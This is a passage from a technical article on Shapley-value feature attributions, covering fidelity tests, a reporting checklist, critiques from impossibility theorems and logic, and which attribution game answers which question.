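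Sarpong and Commey describe a test called infidelity, which measures the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the attributions predict and the actual change when the input is altered. For any given distribution of input changes, the attributions with the lowest infidelity solve a least-squares problem defined by that distribution. Choosing the distribution for the test therefore also determines which attributions score best.

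These tests can still help compare estimators of the same game or find software errors. But they can't show whether the company should use its own applicants or a uniform distribution as references, because that depends on the question the explanation has to answer.

### A reporting checklist

Most disagreements would be easier to resolve if analysts published their choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they present as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. For the explanation with attributions of 0.05 and 0.45, the entries could look like this:

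| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | $f_{both}$; its score for the applicant $(1,1)$ |
| 2. Features and display | Male, good lifter; signed values without rescaling |
| 3. References | All of the company's applicants |
| 4. Rule for absent features | Marginal game |
| 5. Coalitions or path | All four coalitions |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, for this game |
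| 7. Approximation | None |
| 8. Sanity check | Attributions change to 0.1 and 0 for $f_{male}$ |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Squared error of 0.005, with random applicants as replacements |
| 10. Known problems | Uses the model's score for women who lift well, who don't occur in the data |

Items 1 to 5 and item 7 cover most of the information needed to reproduce an attribution or compare it with another. The separate entries for references and the rule for absent features are especially useful because readers often can't determine either from a method's name.

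The checklist's main omission is the base value. Many charts show only the largest attributions, so readers can't use their sum to work out the base value. The checklist also omits the spread of the attributions across references, which would show whether a value near zero comes from large effects that cancel out.

Item 6 needs care because Sarpong and Commey's table of axioms lists TreeSHAP as giving identical attributions to models with identical outputs, which is true only of interventional TreeSHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP's attributions depend on how the tree is arranged, so an analyst who copied the table's entry for that variant would be claiming a property it doesn't have.

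One of their worked examples also shows that a complete checklist can still mislead. The example applies TreeSHAP to a credit model, using 1,000 references from the training data, and reports "no sampling error". The algorithm is exact for those 1,000 references, but another sample would give different attributions. In the bicycle model, the attribution for the hour is about 3 rentals, and 1,000 references would still leave a margin of about ±8 rentals around it.

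For item 9, the same example reports an infidelity of 0.012, measured by adding random noise to the features. TreeSHAP instead replaces features with values from other borrowers, so the test changes the features differently from the method it evaluates. The infidelity would be easier to interpret if the test drew replacement values from the same 1,000 references and the report also gave a competing explanation's infidelity.

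## What may be inferred from a correctly computed attribution

Suppose the moving company states its game, calculates every payoff exactly and gets attributions of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "good lifter". Readers may still draw conclusions that these numbers don't support. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. It also cites an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

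### What an average over coalitions leaves out

Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whether or not the absent features depend on the present ones. One concerns additivity, the part of the linearity axiom that deals with sums of games. Someone who wants to explain one prediction has no obvious reason to add games. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient".

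Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms. One gives zero to every feature that never changes the payoff and divides the total equally among the rest, so in a linear model, a feature with a huge effect would get the same attribution as a feature with a tiny one. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity prevents this, but argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for models that aren't additive.

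Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with a mean of 0. Suppose the company multiplies an applicant's scores on two tests, measured as distances from the average. If she scores 4 and 0.5, the output is 2. The payoff is 0 unless both scores are present, so each gets an attribution of 1. Scores of 200 and 0.01 would also get 1 each. With $d$ features, every feature gets the same attribution, $f(x)/d$, even when their values differ.

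The equal split correctly reflects that replacing either score with random draws lowers the expected output by the same amount, from 2 to 0. But equal attributions don't mean that equal improvements have equal effects. One more point on the first test would add 0.5 to the output, while one more point on the second would add 4.

Reporting the interaction makes this mistake less likely. Here both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 2, so the reader can see that the effect of each score depends on the other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead assigns attributions to groups of features. It proves that attributions to single features can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped attributions.

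Additivity allows an analyst to average attributions over references, people or trees. An analyst can also derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity, by using Young's monotonicity condition.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging many contrasts summarises them sensibly. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about a beetle species whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if the beetle has at least one of two mutations. If we contrast a long-winged beetle that has both mutations with one whose wings wouldn't change, Lipton would cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this explanation incompatible with dividing the outcome among all three features.

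The Shapley values of the single-reference game depend on which beetle serves as the reference:

| Reference beetle | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature, no mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Normal temperature, both mutations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing-lengthening temperature, no mutations | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second reference gives Lipton's answer. An analyst can therefore answer much of this objection by asking about only one contrast, as Merrick and Taly recommend. An average over all beetles would mix the three rows, and its base value might not describe any real beetle, just as no applicant gets a score of 0.5, the base value for $f_{both}$.

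Even a well-chosen contrast doesn't tell a person what to change. Compared with the accepted applicants, a woman who lifts badly gets −0.5 for each feature under $f_{both}$, but improving her lifting alone would leave her score at 0. Kumar and colleagues give an example with only one feature:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ has an output of 2, so her feature gets an attribution of +2. Since her value is above average and its attribution is positive, she might try to raise it further. But 2 is the highest possible output, and any change would lower it.

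These problems remain when the game is changed. With independent features, the marginal game, the conditional game and a single reference at the average all give the same attributions for the product model. The objection applies unless the model has no interactions. In a model without interactions, a feature's attribution under a single reference is exactly how much the output would fall if the feature took the reference's value.

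Kumar and colleagues point to counterfactual explanations as a source of advice on what to change. These methods search for changed inputs that would produce the desired outcome, and some consider only features that a person can alter. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise distinguish the questions of why a model made a decision, how the decision could have been different and which inputs had the most influence. They treat the search for minimal, plausible and actionable changes as an optimisation problem, separate from attribution.

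### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The one-feature example fits Bordt and von Luxburg's point that a Shapley value doesn't show the effect of a small change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general version of this claim. Its theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy linearity and completeness (another name for efficiency), including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of models, meaning one that contains functions that behave differently near the explained input but have the same attributions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

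Suppose two models score applicants on a lifting test alone. The applicant scored 60 and the reference scored 20:

| Lifting test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 59 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 61 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The test has an attribution of 0.8 under both models. A slightly better result would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, and the attribution can't show which model the company uses.

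Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls near the explained input. Sensitivity is the probability that she says "rises" when it does, and specificity is the probability that she says "falls" when it does. The attribution is the same for both models, so she says "rises" with the same probability $p$ for each. Her sensitivity for model A is $p$ and her specificity for model B is $1-p$. In the worst case, therefore,

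$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

Random guessing that ignores the attribution also achieves a sum of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to models with many features and apply it to recommending changes a person could make and to detecting a model's reliance on spurious features.

This is compatible with Merrick and Taly's proof that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero attribution in the marginal game. A nonzero attribution shows that changing the feature changes the model's output somewhere among the composite inputs, though small changes around the applicant may have no effect.

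The theorems start from two requirements that popular methods satisfy, and limit what users can infer from the results. Sarpong and Commey overstate them as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods are therefore bound to disagree.

They also describe the worst case. If the company's model is linear, for example, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the mean gives its coefficient, which determines the effect of any change. A user who knows that better lifting never lowers the score can rule out model B. The attribution of 0.8 still correctly measures how much the test contributed relative to someone who scored 20.

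Specific questions about the model's behaviour near the applicant are often simple to test directly. The company can run the model with a lifting result of 61 and see whether the score rises. To estimate how often a small random change to several features would raise the score, it can try 1,000 such changes, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points for any model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of first defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly.

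Their results cover the marginal version of SHAP and leave the conditional version to future work. The lifting-test example shows that the conditional version can fail too. With only one feature, there are no others to condition on, so the marginal and conditional attributions are equal. If no other applicant scored close to 60, models A and B also have the same average output, so the attribution again fails to distinguish them.

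### Features that no sufficient explanation needs

Other critics start from logic. They define a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one such set contains it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that an irrelevant feature should get zero, a relevant feature should get a nonzero value, and no irrelevant feature should outrank a relevant one. They found Boolean classifiers whose exact Shapley values break all of these rules.

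A classifier with four yes-or-no features shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose a company accepts every local applicant, but accepts applicants from out of town only if they have a driving licence, good lifting ability and work experience. One applicant lives out of town and has all three qualifications. These guarantee her acceptance wherever she lives, and no smaller set of her features does. Living out of town is therefore irrelevant in the logical sense.

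Huang and Marques-Silva use the uniform distribution. The payoffs then depend on how many qualifications are present and whether her residence is:

| Qualifications present | Residence absent | Residence present | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | −0.4375 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley average gives each possible number of qualifications a weight of 1/4, so living out of town gets −0.266. The attributions have to add up to 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375, so each qualification gets 0.234. Living out of town, the irrelevant feature, therefore has the largest attribution in absolute terms.

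A relevant feature can also get an attribution of zero. In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, the first feature decides which of two others the classifier uses. Suppose a company hires movers who pass a lifting test and office staff who pass a typing test. For a mover applicant who passes both tests, the type of job gets exactly 0, although "mover" and "passed lifting" together form a minimal sufficient explanation. For a mover applicant who passes typing but fails lifting, and is rejected, typing gets +1/8, although it doesn't affect whether movers are hired.

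*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes from such cases that the concept of Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed". It suggests excluding some sets of features when calculating a feature's importance.

The reply is that the two sides define relevance differently. An attribution measures how a feature changes the expected output when other features are still unknown, while a sufficient explanation identifies only features that guarantee the outcome. In the company's model, living out of town did count against the applicant, although her qualifications outweighed it, and the sufficient explanation leaves this out. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the same difference in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*. SHAP measures contributions starting from the expected output, whereas an index of voting power measures how likely a voter is to be critical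 to a winning coalition. They see this difference as the reason SHAP misleads.

The critique does refute the common inference that a large attribution shows the decision depended on the feature. Moving into town would not have changed this applicant's result, despite the large attribution to location. The critique also shows that a feature whose exact attribution is zero can still be important to the decision.

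Huang and Marques-Silva originally thought that any new game that solved the problem would probably make the values much harder to compute. For one class of Boolean circuits, a fast algorithm can compute the usual Shapley values, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. If a new game gave zero to exactly the irrelevant features, computing its values would also show which features are relevant.

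A year later, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva attributed the problem to the earlier games rather than the Shapley value, and proposed new games in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). One building block of the new games is a similarity test, which replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the explained prediction and 0 otherwise. For numerical predictions, the test can allow a small tolerance.

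The similarity test helps when a classifier's classes are numbers. Suppose the company puts everyone with a driving licence in pay grade 3, good lifters without a licence in grade 4 and everyone else in grade 0. For a good lifter with a licence, the licence alone guarantees grade 3, yet under the uniform distribution it gets an attribution of 0 and lifting gets 0.5. The test changes the output to 1 if the grade is 3 and 0 otherwise, and the licence then gets 0.5 and lifting 0. But in the out-of-town example the output is already 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so the test changes nothing.

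A stronger remedy is to use a game whose value is 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Any sufficient coalition contains a minimal sufficient explanation. If feature $i$ is irrelevant, that explanation doesn't include $i$, so the coalition remains sufficient when $i$ is removed. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes the game's value and gets an attribution of zero. In the out-of-town example, each qualification gets 1/3 and residence gets 0.

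This sufficiency game has drawbacks too. It does not show that living out of town was a disadvantage. A single exceptional input, even one that never occurs, can make a coalition insufficient, so almost every feature in a complicated model may count as relevant. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) acknowledge that the game also ignores the information in insufficient sets. Their new scores include these sets and measure how well each feature excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs close to the explained one that get a different prediction.

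The published counterexamples have independent features, so they apply to both the marginal and the conditional game. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) leaves games with a fixed reference to future work, but the out-of-town example shows that the criticism also applies to some of them. If the reference is a local applicant without qualifications, residence gets −0.75 and each qualification gets 0.25. If the reference is an out-of-town applicant without qualifications, residence gets 0 and each qualification gets 1/3, the same values as in the sufficiency game.

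### Matching the question to the game

An exact attribution can support a conclusion only if its game fits the question, and some questions have no suitable game. Kumar and colleagues mention several that data scientists ask, such as whether a feature contains a processing error, whether the model relies on an artefact of its training data and whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. Shapley values may prompt someone to investigate these questions, but they don't answer them.

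Causal questions need particular care because the model's output differs from the outcome in the world. Under $f_{male}$, being male causes a high score, but this doesn't show that being male makes anyone a better mover. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state. The causal game includes such assumptions in its graph, but its payoffs are still outputs of the model, so even with a correct graph it shows how a change in the world would affect the prediction, not whether the applicant would do the job well.

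| Question | Game that answers it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this feature? | Marginal | A nonzero value proves that it does, but zero doesn't prove that it doesn't |
| What separates this applicant from accepted ones? | Marginal, with accepted applicants as references | Interactions are split equally, so changing one feature may have no effect |
| How much does knowing this feature help predict the output? | Conditional | A feature that the model ignores can get credit |
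| Which features are needed to guarantee the outcome? | Sufficiency | One exceptional input can change the answer |
| What would change the outcome? | None | Run the model on changed inputs or search for a counterfactual explanation |
| How would a change in the world affect the prediction? | Causal, in part | Needs a correct causal graph, and the values are averages over coalitions, not effects of single actions |
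| What causes the outcome in the world? | None | Needs an experiment or a causal analysis of the outcome itself |
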